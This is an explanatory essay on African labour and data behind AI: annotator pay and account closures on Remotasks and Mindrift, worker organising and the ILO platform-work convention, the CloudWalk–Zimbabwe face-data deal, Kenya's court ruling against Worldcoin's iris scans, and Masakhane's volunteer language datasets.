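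Some users had already lost money. Mophat Okinyi, who had worked for both Sama and Remotasks, collected their testimonies in *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (2024). Okinyi reports that AirTM, the service workers used to withdraw their earnings, began investigating payments from Remotasks in December 2023. It then froze accounts because of claims that users had obtained the money improperly, and returned the money to Remotasks. One worker, Chris, could no longer pay his rent and moved in with a friend.

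In CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*, Kanyugi alleges that Remotasks used to close accounts for supposed violations the day before payday. The company replied that it had paid for all work done "in line with our community guidelines". In AFP's *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, Daxia Rojas reports that the company later told AFP it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but that it had closed labellers' accounts because they broke its rules.

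These explanations are hard to reconcile. Rule-breaking would explain closing individual accounts, but the email said Remotasks was leaving the whole country. Each may be true for different people, because cheating does happen. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a WhatsApp group, run from a Kenyan phone number, that offered ready-made accounts on Outlier, another Scale AI platform. Scale therefore had some grounds for suspicion. But honest annotators had no way to prove their honesty, since the company held the work records and the money. Nobody outside the company knows how many accounts it closed with money still in them, or how much money was in them.

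### Mindrift's pool of graduates

Mindrift advertises for "AI tutors" and "AI trainers", often with degrees, to correct and improve chatbots' answers. Its parent company, Toloka, belongs to the Nebius group in the Netherlands, so the intermediary is European, though the chatbots may not be. Arends and Cleary collected Mindrift's job advertisements from March to July 2025 and interviewed workers in South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria for the Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025).

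They counted over 5,770 advertisements with only 238 job titles, about 24 for each title. The advertisements covered 62 countries, and South Africa had the third most. Mindrift said that it posts each role in many regions because people anywhere can apply. That would explain much of the repetition, since a role open in 24 countries produces 24 advertisements. The repetition is less misleading than the advertisements' failure to mention that someone who passes the selection may get no work.

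Tasneem, a South African who had been with Mindrift for over a year, spent much of her day refreshing the screen. When the company announced a project called Elephant, workers had to post an elephant emoji to show their interest, and those who responded slowly missed out. In July 2025 Mindrift celebrated its 10,000th member on Discord, the chat service it uses. Tasneem thought there was "definitely not enough work for 10,000 people". Mindrift replied that the number of tasks rises and falls with demand, and that it needs a large pool because contributors usually work only a few hours a week.

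Blessing, a Nigerian, spent nearly three months on tests and another month waiting for her first task. Six months after she joined, Mindrift blocked her account for breaking a rule that it would not identify. She never received the roughly $140 left in it.

Platforms that pay piece rates spend almost nothing to keep a large pool of workers. If Mindrift paid 10,000 people $1 an hour for ten hours of waiting a week, it would spend $100,000 a week. Instead, it can tell a client that 50 vetted cybersecurity experts are ready to start, without paying them to wait. Researchers whom Arends and Cleary interviewed call this labour hedging and believe that it helps platforms win contracts and impress investors. They cited no client or investor who confirmed this, but one of them, Adio Dinika of the Distributed AI Research Institute, had seen workers form cooperatives to sell annotation themselves and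 fail to attract clients because they had too few members. Africans who want to own more of the annotation business face the same obstacle.

### Video labelling for Chinese clients

*The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models* (Dosunmu and Waithira, 2025), published by Rest of World, is the best account of Chinese demand for this work. It describes a man named Ken at his laptop in Nairobi at three in the morning, replaying short clips to decide whether they were in slow motion. Middlemen recruit people like Ken and pass them the work through WhatsApp groups. The reported pay is about 700 Kenyan shillings ($5.40) for a shift of up to 12 hours.

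A full shift at that price comes to 45 cents an hour, almost the same as Kanyugi's rate after deductions. Someone who worked 26 full shifts a month, or 312 hours, would make 18,200 shillings, less than the 20,000 that new workers at Sama reported as basic pay in 2023.

The evidence is thin. It rests on ten interviews, and the link to Chinese firms is inferred from the content of the videos rather than from contracts or payment records. The interviews show that such work exists in Kenya, but not how common it is or whether 700 shillings is the usual pay. The videos could have come from a reseller, or from a company outside China building a product for Chinese users. Because the amount the clients paid the middlemen is not known, it is impossible to tell which of them kept most of the gain.

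### The same work in richer countries

The table compares these figures with local wages and with American pay on the same platform. The dates and methods differ, so small differences mean little.

| Work | Reported pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Remotasks in Kenya, early years | $5–10 |
| Remotasks in Kenya, start of 2023 | $1–3 |
| Remotasks in the United States, 2023 | $10–25 |
| CloudFactory office in Kenya, before 2020 | $1.20 |
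| Videos for Chinese clients, 2025 | $0.45 |
| Minimum wage, Nairobi receptionist, early 2023 | $1.52 |
| Average Kenyan earnings | about $3 |

The first four lines come from Dzieza. The last is converted from the monthly average of $590 given by Pidoux and colleagues, assuming a 45-hour week. So Remotasks began as a well-paid job by Kenyan standards and became a poorly paid one within about four years.

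By 2023 Kenyans on Remotasks earned roughly a tenth of what Americans did. Dzieza describes Anna, in Texas, who made about $14 an hour talking to Sparrow, a chatbot Google DeepMind was developing, and Victor, in Nairobi, who made about $3 an hour on tasks whose instructions nearly matched OpenAI's. Both jobs trained chatbots for leading American laboratories, though the work wasn't identical.

On some views of fairness, lower prices in Kenya justify part of this gap. Food and rent cost less in Nairobi than in Texas, though not ten times less, and an annotator's equipment is not cheap there. In Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, Kanyugi complains that workers have to invest in good machines and their education but earn only a few cents per task.

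Platforms openly defend setting pay by region. Mindrift bases its rates partly on cost-of-living indexes. A Scale spokesperson told Dzieza that its economists consider the skills required and regional living costs, among other things, "to ensure fair and competitive compensation". Scale repeated to Rojas its assurance that it pays at least the local minimum wage. This could be true of time spent on tasks but not of the whole working day. An annotator who gets $1.52 for each hour of labelling makes $1.11 an hour over the whole day if 26.8 per cent of it is unpaid.

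The trade in accounts suggests that location keeps some capable people out of better-paid work. The accounts offered in the WhatsApp group were based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Outlier advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in fields such as biology, according to Rojas. Buying an account makes sense only if the buyer expects to do the work well enough to get paid.

### Why the threat of leaving keeps pay low

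Unlike Sama, a platform can stop sending work to Kenya without closing an office or paying for redundancies. Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, a Kenyan civil rights activist, told CBS News that when workers push for protection, many of these companies "shut down and they move to a neighboring country".

In any negotiation, each side's power depends on what it would lose if the deal fell through. Suppose a platform pays Kenyans $1 for an hour of labelling that is worth $10 to its client. Annotators in another country would also accept $1, but finding and training them would cost the platform 20 cents per hour of work. The Kenyans can push their pay as high as $1.20, but at $1.25 the platform would save money by leaving. The $10 value to the client doesn't affect that limit, so the result of the division test can keep getting worse as AI becomes more valuable, even if nobody cuts wages.

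The surplus of workers inside Kenya has the same effect. Kanyugi told Computer Weekly that employers have little reason to pay more because they already have a replacement ready when someone gives up. Joan Kinyua, who has worked for more than 20 annotation companies, told Arends and Cleary that pay falls as more people join, even for the most skilled workers.

Relocation doesn't always hurt Africans as a group. If a platform moves work from Nairobi to Kampala, Ugandans get the work that Kenyans lose. But Remotasks left Nigeria as well as Kenya, and nobody has established where the work went. Some tasks are also hard to move. An annotator with a rare skill, such as fluency in a language that few others online can write, costs more than 20 cents to replace and can ask for higher pay.

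### Organising without an employer

Kanyugi, Kinyua and other Kenyan annotators have tried to gain some of that bargaining power by acting together. Ten of them formed a group at the end of 2023, hoping to start a trade union. This proved difficult, so in early 2025 they founded the Data Labelers Association instead. Within months it had about 800 members, most of whom kept their membership secret for fear of reprisals from the platforms.

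The association wants clear contracts, pay that reflects the difficulty of a task, psychological support and a way to contest decisions. Koebler reports that it also wants to end strict non-disclosure agreements and negotiate collective agreements with the companies between annotators and large technology firms. Its president helped develop a model contract and a voluntary code of conduct for the industry, according to the summary of Kinyua (2025) in *Building Ethical AI from the Ground Up*.

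Kanyugi told Arets that CloudFactory was already willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses. CloudFactory has run an office in Kenya, so leaving would be harder for it than for a company that operates only through a website. Remotasks left Kenya before the association was formed, and in late 2025 the association was still considering suing it.

Kinyua (2026), in *Human Capital*, has most faith in "naming and shaming", because companies with famous products dislike bad publicity. But workers have to know whom to name. Joe didn't know he was working for Scale, and Ken's clients can only be inferred, which makes the campaign against secrecy more important. Kinyua also describes an alliance with gig workers in countries including the Philippines and the United States. If annotators in several countries refused the same low rate, a platform would save less by moving the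 work between them. But an association of 800 is far too small to enforce such a refusal alone.

### Pay standards and the platform-work treaty

Fairwork rates platforms as well as outsourcing firms like Sama. It gives a platform one point if workers are paid on time for all completed work, and a second if most earn at least their local minimum wage. Only four of the 16 platforms in its 2025 ratings got the second point. Remotasks scored two out of ten and got neither pay point. A missing point means that Fairwork found too little evidence to award it, which doesn't prove that the platform underpays.

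Since the previous ratings, Remotasks had started paying annotators for the time they spend loading and reviewing tasks before they start, and had limited how many tasks one person can claim. But it had left Kenya by the time the new ratings came out, so these improvements did little for the people Okinyi interviewed.

The most useful idea came from Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance platform whose score rose from one to eight and which now requires clients to estimate how long a job will take, so that workers can check the fee against their minimum wage. To meet Nairobi's minimum of $1.52 an hour, Kanyugi's three-hour task would have to pay at least $4.56 instead of $2, or $6.23 if the fee also covered his unpaid time. Fairwork acknowledges that Elharefa's rules are still only on paper. Elharefa also sells services such as translation and marketing, where clients can't replace workers as easily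 as they can in annotation.

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted Convention 193, a treaty on gig work, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch reports in *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) that the convention covers online data labelling and that the United States voted against it. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and takes effect a year after the second ratification. Negotiators ran out of time to finish the recommendation meant to give governments more detailed guidance.

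The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) would help annotators in those countries most when a platform shuts them out. If an automated system closed an account or withheld money, an annotator like Blessing could request a written explanation and a review with "appropriate human involvement". The law of the country where the work is done should "preferably" govern the terms, which would make it easier for a Nigerian to bring a claim at home.

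The convention does much less for pay. It guarantees the minimum wage only to workers in an employment relationship and asks governments to consider extending it to others. Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* counts this as a loss because freelance workers can still be paid piece rates below the minimum. A government can avoid this by classifying annotators as employees, but it has a reason not to if it fears losing platforms to neighbouring countries.

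The convention has two other gaps that matter for these cases. It requires platforms to pay in full and on time whatever is due under the law or the contract, but if the contract promises money only for accepted tasks, a platform may owe nothing for rejected ones. It also defines a digital labour platform as one that uses automated decision-making systems, so it may not cover a middleman who hands out videos in a WhatsApp group and picks the workers himself.

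Clients could set their own minimum pay, and if it applied in every country, firms could not avoid it by moving the work. Anthropic told Rojas that it requires pay of at least $16 an hour for data labellers, though it is unclear whether this covers annotators in Africa or who checks compliance. At that rate, Kanyugi would have earned $48 for his three hours.

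## Face images from Zimbabwe and iris scans from Kenya

Annotators can compare what a task pays with what an hour of their time is worth to them, but people who supply a face photograph or iris scan can't judge their payment this way. The scan takes seconds, a company may use it for years, and a person can't replace their iris if the scan leaks. CloudWalk, a Chinese company, sought face images through a deal with the government of Zimbabwe, while Worldcoin, whose developer has companies in the United States and Germany, offered individual Kenyans cryptocurrency for iris scans.

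### Why firms want African faces

A face recognition system turns each photograph into a list of numbers and treats two photographs as showing the same person if their lists are close enough. It learns which differences matter from the faces in its training data. Those faces were mainly white and East Asian, according to MERICS's *African networks, smartphones*. A system trained on few African faces is more likely to confuse one African with another.

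Face recognition software can make two kinds of error. In a false match, it takes two different people for one. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise the same person in two photographs. Testers run the software on large sets of photographs of known people and compare the error rates across demographic groups. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms this way in 2019, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and with good photographs they were highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces. False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

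If police compare a wanted man's photograph with the faces of 50,000 passers-by, a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about five false alarms. A rate ten times as high produces about 50.

Some algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces in the same test, which suggests that training data explains part of the gap. The 2019 figures help explain why firms wanted African faces at the time, but they are less useful for judging the size of the gap today. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. This often-quoted study tested software that guesses a person's gender, which is a different task from recognising who someone is.

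A firm that closes the gap can sell to African phone buyers, banks, airports and police forces. Zheng's *Capturing the Face* compares CloudWalk with Transsion, a Chinese phone maker. Transsion already had over 30 per cent of the African smartphone market when it launched a camera tuned for dark skin in April 2018. It had reportedly analysed several million photographs of dark-skinned Africans, and it is unclear where most of them came from. Its African customers at least got a camera designed for them, although video reviewers found that its "beautification" feature lightened skin slightly.

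### What Zimbabwe and CloudWalk announced

CloudWalk, a company from Guangzhou in southern China, signed a strategic partnership with Zimbabwe's government in March 2018, according to Quartz's *China is exporting facial recognition software to Africa, expanding its vast database*. Zimbabweans learned about the deal largely from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, to which CloudWalk had sent a statement. The *Digest* (2018) of MISA Zimbabwe, a local media-rights group, called the details of the government's new agreements with China "sketchy".

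CloudWalk was to help Zimbabwe build a national facial recognition database, and to supply recognition technology for a financial network and for security at airports, railway stations and bus stations, according to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project*. RADII's *China Exports Facial Scan Tech to Zimbabwe* lists infrared cameras, a recognition engine and a data analysis platform among the equipment. It is not clear how much money, if any, Zimbabwe was to pay.

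Accounts of what Zimbabwe owed in return differ. The U.S. Treasury stated in December 2021 that the agreement required the government to send images from the new surveillance network to CloudWalk so that the company could improve its software. Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean's face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* describes a trade of infrastructure for access to voters' digitised faces.

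The difference matters for consent because registered voters at least agreed to be photographed, though in order to vote, while people who walk past a camera in a bus station have agreed to nothing. Even the voters hardly had a free choice, since people who refused to give photographs and fingerprints risked being unable to vote, according to Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China's AI aspirations) threw a wrench* (2020). There is no sign that the government asked anyone in either group whether a foreign company could train software on their face.

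### Whether any faces reached China

The evidence that Zimbabwe transferred face images to CloudWalk is weak, though many later accounts treat the transfer as a fact. In May 2018 CloudWalk was still training its software on data it had collected itself while it waited for a database from Zimbabwe, according to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*. Zimbabwe first had to build cameras and networks, and an approaching election had already affected the project.

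That information came from an interview that Yao Zhiqiang, a director at CloudWalk's research centre, gave to Global Times. Zheng identifies the interview as the key source for the transfer, and found that the newspaper had since deleted it and that it survives only in a web archive. Zheng nonetheless writes that the agreement "led to the mass collection" of Zimbabweans' data, citing Chinese press reports from 2018. One report's headline described the project as still in the database-building stage.

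The U.S. Treasury's statement describes what the agreement required, not what Zimbabwe delivered, so it carries less weight than a Treasury statement normally would. It also closely resembles a passage that The Atlantic published 15 months earlier (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020), so the two may rest on the same evidence.

Another article on Global Voices makes the most definite claim, that CloudWalk is "already harvesting the data of millions of Zimbabweans" from voter registration. Biometric Update's headline says CloudWalk has the faces, but its article says only that the company is "getting nearer" to a database of all registered voters.

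Some cameras do seem to have been installed. Zheng cites research by L. Travers, whose local informants said that CloudWalk-powered cameras were aimed at opposition members, civil society leaders and people who discuss politics online. Travers found that the cameras were not in high-crime areas and had not led to any convictions. But Zimbabwe also accepted facial recognition technology from Hikvision, another Chinese company (Biometric Update, *Zimbabwe to use Hikvision facial recognition technology for border control*), and a bystander can't easily tell whose software a camera uses.

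*The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa* (Gagliardone, 2020) found that Chinese surveillance projects on the continent were much more chaotic in practice than their reputation suggests, which is another reason for caution. Zimbabwe may have sent CloudWalk millions of face images, a small sample or none. The record shows only that there was an agreement in 2018 and that the company was still waiting for its data that May.

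### Worldcoin's offer to Kenyans

Worldcoin, now called World, sells proof that someone online is a real person. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded its developer, Tools for Humanity. To join, a person looks into the Orb, a ball-shaped camera that photographs their irises. Software turns each iris pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone who has already joined, so that nobody can sign up twice.

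This is much harder than unlocking a phone, because the system compares every newcomer with every existing member. If the chance of confusing two strangers is one in a million and a million people have joined, a newcomer has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false match. The company therefore needed extremely low error rates for people everywhere, which gave it good reason to collect iris scans from many countries early on.

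Kenyans who gave a scan were offered 25 tokens, worth about 7,000 shillings ($45 to $50) at the time, according to the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). The annotators who labelled videos for Chinese clients would have needed ten 12-hour shifts to earn that much. The company also paid Orb operators for each person they enrolled.

Worldcoin began scanning irises in Kenya in May 2021, but registrations surged two years later. *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports that over 350,000 Kenyans registered within a week of the launch, making up a quarter of Worldcoin's users worldwide. If each received 25 tokens, worth about 7,000 shillings, the total was about 2.45 billion shillings, or $16 million to $18 million. The tokens cost Worldcoin much less than that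 because the project created them itself, and when Kenyans sold them, the cash came from the cryptocurrency's buyers.

The evidence that iris images trained the company's models comes mainly from Kenya's data protection commissioner, whose account the High Court summarised. In 2022 the company told the commissioner that the first phase of its project was a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase". Its consent form asked people to let it send their iris data to Germany and other countries to train neural networks. A single consent covered checking that a person had not already signed up, improving the algorithms and training staff, so Kenyans who wanted the tokens also had to agree to AI training.

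### Suspension, defence and ruling

The commissioner had been questioning the project for more than a year before the rush. In June 2022 the commissioner told Tools for Humanity to restrict its processing of Kenyans' data until 60 days had passed or it had shown a clear lawful basis. The company stopped Orb sign-ups but kept its app running. In September its lawyers said it would go ahead with processing. The judge later called this "utter defiance", which seems harsh, since 83 days had passed by then. The company has less excuse for scanning large crowds in July 2023, because the commissioner had told it on 30 May to stop collecting sensitive data immediately. The government suspended the project on 2 August, and the commissioner cancelled the company's registration in September.

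Tools for Humanity and its partners argued in court that people had taken part voluntarily and with informed consent, and denied paying anyone conventional money for data. They had submitted a privacy risk assessment in June 2022 and updated it in 2023. The company had also told the commissioner that it minimized its use of data and that users had to accept its terms and privacy notice. Its Kenyan agent, Platinum De Plus, added that people could withdraw and have their data deleted.

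The agent also claimed that it only did marketing, but a government investigation had found that some Worldcoin staff installed the app on people's phones and accepted the terms for them. If so, a user's "acceptance" of the terms is weak evidence of consent.

On 5 May 2025 Justice Aburili ruled that the companies had violated Kenyans' constitutional right to privacy. She held that they had collected the data without first registering or properly assessing the risks, had sent it abroad without showing that it would be protected, and had not obtained free, specific and informed consent. She gave them seven days to destroy the data. She also barred them from collecting more without an adequate risk assessment or by offering cryptocurrency in exchange for consent.

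The commissioner confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans' Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). The notice came eight months after the deadline, though the company may have deleted the data earlier. The investigation caused part of the delay before the ruling. The commissioner had asked the court for orders to secure the data while inquiries continued, according to a ruling published by Kenya Law (2024).

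Katiba Institute, the constitutional rights group that led the case, welcomed the deletion. Its director said companies treat Africa as "an extractable data source". But deleting an image does not remove what a model has learned from it. The judge ordered the companies to destroy personal biometric data but did not mention trained models, so Tools for Humanity may still benefit from the Kenyan scans.

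She neither awarded compensation nor ordered anyone to return their tokens. A Kenyan who signed up in July 2023 and sold the tokens at once therefore made about 7,000 shillings and, by 2026, no longer had a scan on file. Unless the data leaked before it was deleted, that person did well on the counterfactual test.

World has continued to operate elsewhere. Its foundation raised $52.5 million in July 2026 (PYMNTS, *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*, 2026), and by October World was offering its proof of humanity to banks (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026). Nobody outside the company can say how much of its value comes from Kenyan iris scans.

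### Whether payment can make up for weak consent

A government should be able to negotiate better terms than an individual. One Kenyan's refusal of 25 tokens made almost no difference to Worldcoin, and individuals could not bargain for more. Zimbabwe's government could withhold millions of face images at once and demand jobs, royalties or free software in exchange. It also made requests of its own. Yao said that its officials had come to Guangzhou looking for a wide package of infrastructure and technology, and Gagliardone found that Chinese support for African telecommunications mostly followed African governments' requests.

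The government, however, asked for surveillance equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Beijing presented the deal as "win-win" because Chinese firms would get varied training data and Zimbabwe would get advanced tools to monitor its population. Those tools harm an opposition activist in Harare, and a larger payment of the same kind would leave the activist worse off. Payment to a state can therefore make up for missing consent only if the state uses it for things the people in the photographs want, and Zimbabweans had no say in how it was used.

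The Kenyan case is harder, because the people who gave the data also received the payment. The judge gave two reasons for thinking that the payment had spoiled their consent. The weaker one was that tokens might be "an irresistible incentive" for vulnerable people. Amnesty International Kenya (2025) similarly complained that the project had targeted vulnerable communities with a promise of financial inclusion. But wages also lead poor people to do things they would not do for nothing, and few would conclude that a poor person cannot validly accept a job. The argument also has the awkward implication that a company paying 700 shillings for a scan respects people more than one paying 7,000, and that a company paying nothing respects them most.

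The judge's other reason was that people did not know what they were agreeing to. More money can't fix that, because people need the missing facts to judge the price. Suppose a leaked scan would cost its owner 700,000 shillings through fraud. If the chance of a leak is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 700 shillings and a payment of 7,000 is generous. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected loss is 35,000 shillings and the same payment is too low. A person who doesn't know where the scan is going or what the company will do with it can't tell whether the payment is enough to cover the risk.

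The ruling bans consent obtained through cryptocurrency but does not settle whether a company may pay for consent in cash. The applicants had asked the judge to order the government to issue guidelines on the commercial use of personal data. She declined because the commissioner had shown that work on legislation was under way.

Worldcoin could have avoided much of the problem by asking people to join and to allow AI training as two separate requests. If it had given 25 tokens to everyone who joined, whatever they decided about AI training, those who agreed to it would have done so freely. It could then have offered the others an additional sum for the use of their scans, and learned what price Kenyans put on them.

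## Masakhane: volunteer language research and its use by large firms

Masakhane is a network of African language researchers whose name means "we build together" in isiZulu. Acumen Magazine's *Building AI for African languages* puts its membership at more than 2,000. Members release translations, labelled sentences and trained models that anyone can download. They know that large firms can use this work, unlike the Kenyans who sold iris scans to Worldcoin without knowing what they were agreeing to.

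### Recruiting the missing researchers

Masakhane began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning school. Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues (2020) write in *Masakhane* that its founders wanted to build a community of African researchers in natural language processing (AI that deals with human language), produce datasets and tools, and learn how a scattered group can do research together.

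Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) note in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* that only five of the 2,695 affiliations at the field's five main conferences in 2018 were African institutions. Text in African languages was also scarce. In May 2020, Wikipedia had 32,572 articles in Yoruba, which has about 40 million speakers, and none in Luo, which has over four million.

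Nekoto and colleagues argue that these two shortages are connected. A translation system depends on people who write texts, translate them, select the data, train the model and judge the results. When outsiders do the last three jobs for a language they can't read, they miss misspelled or mismatched sentences and have to rely on automatic scores. Crowdsourcing doesn't solve this because speakers only supply data, whereas participatory research involves them at every stage, including choosing what to study.

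Masakhane therefore required no qualifications. Members met online every week, voted on the agenda and learned to train models from tutorials that ran on Google's free Colab service, so someone who joined to translate school materials could end up building the translation system. Within a year, more than 400 people from at least 20 countries had joined. They published 46 benchmarks, each a trained model with a score for later researchers to beat, mostly for translation from English into 39 African languages. Nigerian members also translated their own stories and undergraduate theses into Yoruba and Igbo, and a Namibian member ran sessions at which Damara speakers recorded phrases about clothing, songs and prayers.

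Having speakers in the group made a measurable difference. Most of the models had learned from JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses' publications, and did well when tested on text from the same collection. Eleven volunteers then corrected 707 translations in ten days, including some from a COVID-19 survey. The scores below use BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words match a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

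| Language | Training sentences | Score on religious text | Score on COVID-19 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 |

The Dendi system was useless outside religion, although its first score did not show this. If anything, the survey scores are too high, because the volunteers edited the machine's translations and changed only what they thought was wrong. The Yoruba result may reflect a lenient corrector as much as a good model. Even so, an outside team with only the religious test would have published four respectable scores and missed the Dendi system's failure.

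Members received authorship credit but no money. The 2020 papers list the symbol ∀, meaning "for all", as first author to represent the whole community, and *Masakhane* puts the other names in random order. More than ten participants later published their own research. For someone without a research degree, a first publication can lead to a place on a doctoral programme, so unpaid work can pass the counterfactual test, but only for people who can support themselves while they wait for that reward.

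### One dataset from news site to download

MasakhaNER (2021), one of the network's best-known datasets, is used to train and test systems for named entity recognition, which means finding the names in a text and labelling each by type. In "Amina flew to Kano on Friday", for example, a system should mark Amina as a person, Kano as a location and Friday as a date. Search engines and news-monitoring services rely on named entity recognition.

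*Building Low-Resource African Language Corpora* (Mbogho, Awuor and colleagues, 2025) describes how Masakhane members made a dataset of labelled names. They took about 30,000 sentences from online news sites in ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Luo and Yoruba. Community volunteers marked every person, organisation, location and date. Several people labelled the same names so that disagreements would expose mistakes. The volunteers were not paid, but all of them became co-authors of the paper.

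Masakhane then released the result under CC BY 4.0, according to *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025). Anyone can use the dataset, for profit or not, as long as they credit its creators. A company that keeps its training data secret gives no credit, and the creators have no easy way to find out whether it used the dataset.

A large firm could easily have afforded to pay for the volunteers' labour. If two people each spent a minute on every sentence, the labelling took 1,000 hours. That would have cost $1,520 at the 2023 minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist, or $16,000 at the $16 an hour that Anthropic says it requires for data labellers. The firm would have had more trouble finding people who spoke the ten languages, understood the task and cared enough to argue over difficult cases.

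Volunteering also has limits. Mbogho and colleagues collected text and speech in three Kenyan languages. They found that Kidaw'ida speakers' initial excitement often didn't lead to long-term work, and they recommend reasonable pay. Their own contributors got small stipends from the Lacuna Fund, which Google's philanthropic arm helped set up. The team published the data on open platforms, so Google can use it on the same terms as everyone else.

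### What Meta demonstrably used

Meta's No Language Left Behind project offers the best evidence of a large firm using this research, because Meta disclosed an unusual amount about it. In July 2022 the company released NLLB-200, a model that translates between 200 languages, 55 of them African by Meta's count. It also published a program for downloading the public translation data it had gathered for training. Bonaventure Dossou and Chris Emezue compiled one of the collections in that data, which pairs sentences in Fon, a language of Benin, with French. Nekoto and colleagues count Dossou and Emezue's work on Fon among the results of Masakhane's mentoring.

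Meta collected Masakhane members' data for training. Its filters may have removed some sentences, and nobody has measured how much the rest improved the model.

Meta used another Masakhane dataset, MAFAND-MT, to test how well NLLB-200 translated text unlike that in Meta's own test set. MAFAND-MT contains news translations in 16 African languages. Testing does not train the model, but it shows the developer which languages need more work. Tests also help the public, because without them a company could advertise support for a language and nobody could easily contradict it. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) reports that the best commercial model averaged only 59 per cent on AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages. That model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken.

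African researchers have also improved Meta's data through work that Meta did not commission. Marivate and several colleagues found and corrected errors in four African languages in FLORES, the test set that Meta's researchers built and that much of the field uses to compare translation systems.

Researchers at large firms took part in some of the research from the start. Angela Fan of Meta, who also worked on No Language Left Behind, was the third author of the paper that introduced MAFAND-MT. People at Google Research and Amazon co-wrote Masakhane's 2020 paper. Joint authorship shows that the firms' researchers knew the data well and helped to produce it, but not that the firms built products with it.

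The firms have also given money, although the papers name no amounts. A Google Cloud grant paid for the computing behind Masakhane's models for languages with larger datasets. Marivate, whose survey criticises extractive research, thanks Nvidia, Google.org, OpenAI and Meta for gifts. This support pays for research that might not happen otherwise, but it leaves African researchers dependent on the companies whose conduct they assess.

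Hiring is harder to trace, because an affiliation with Google may mean either that the company recruited a volunteer or that one of its employees volunteered. David Adelani, who led both MasakhaNER and MAFAND-MT, later held a DeepMind-funded fellowship at University College London. Nobody has published a count of members who took jobs at large firms, so it is unclear how common this reward is.

Meta continued to work with African groups on later models. In November 2025 it released Omnilingual ASR, which transcribes speech in more than 1,600 languages. Meta named Lanfrica and NaijaVoices, both of which Emezue helped to found, among its partners. Based on this model, Marivate estimates that at least 150 of Africa's 2,144 languages now have some speech recognition.

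### What remains a guess

There is no such record for ChatGPT or Gemini. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) write that commercial language models have trained on datasets including MasakhaNER 2.0 (a later version covering 20 languages) and MAFAND-MT. They give no evidence for this and acknowledge elsewhere that neither OpenAI nor Google reveals how much of its training data is in each language.

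It is reasonable to guess that large technology firms train their models on Masakhane's datasets. The datasets are free, easy to find and better than most text in African languages, and AI companies collect text from across the web.

Adjovi and colleagues compared Hausa text from two commercial models with the training text of MasakhaNER 2.0 by counting how often each three-letter sequence occurs. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions, OpenAI's model scored 0.10 and Google's 0.07. Both scores are below 0.15, the level above which they consider copying plausible. They attribute OpenAI's higher score to more natural Hausa. Any two collections of good Hausa prose will share many letter sequences.

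Even if OpenAI used the dataset, it can't account for much of a chatbot's ability in Hausa. The first MasakhaNER dataset averaged about 3,000 sentences per language, while the BBC and Voice of America have published news in Hausa for years. Named entity labels also do little to help a model write. A few thousand good sentences could help far more for a language like Fon, which has hardly any text online.

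### Suppliers of data

Many African researchers object less to any one company's use of a dataset than to collecting and cleaning data while firms abroad build the products and keep the profits. Chenai Chair, who heads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, a newer organisation that grew out of the network, doesn't want Africans only to collect datasets. In *Reframing Impact Linguistic Diversity* (2026), Chair recalls that before the pandemic people laughed at advocates of African-language AI because they thought internet access was the continent's real problem. Investment has arrived now that firms see a market, and Chair's advice is to "follow the money".

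Marivate similarly complains that research institutions, many of them in rich countries, ask communities for hours of skilled annotation but offer little money, recognition or say over the resulting models. The need for this work is growing. Researchers could once roughly score a translation with a simple word count, but judging whether a chatbot's medical advice in Tsonga is accurate and polite takes someone who knows the language and culture well. Such people are scarce, and Marivate thinks the field uses up their goodwill as if it were unlimited.

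Open licences make the imbalance worse, Okorie and Omino argue, because equal terms favour whoever has the most computing power.

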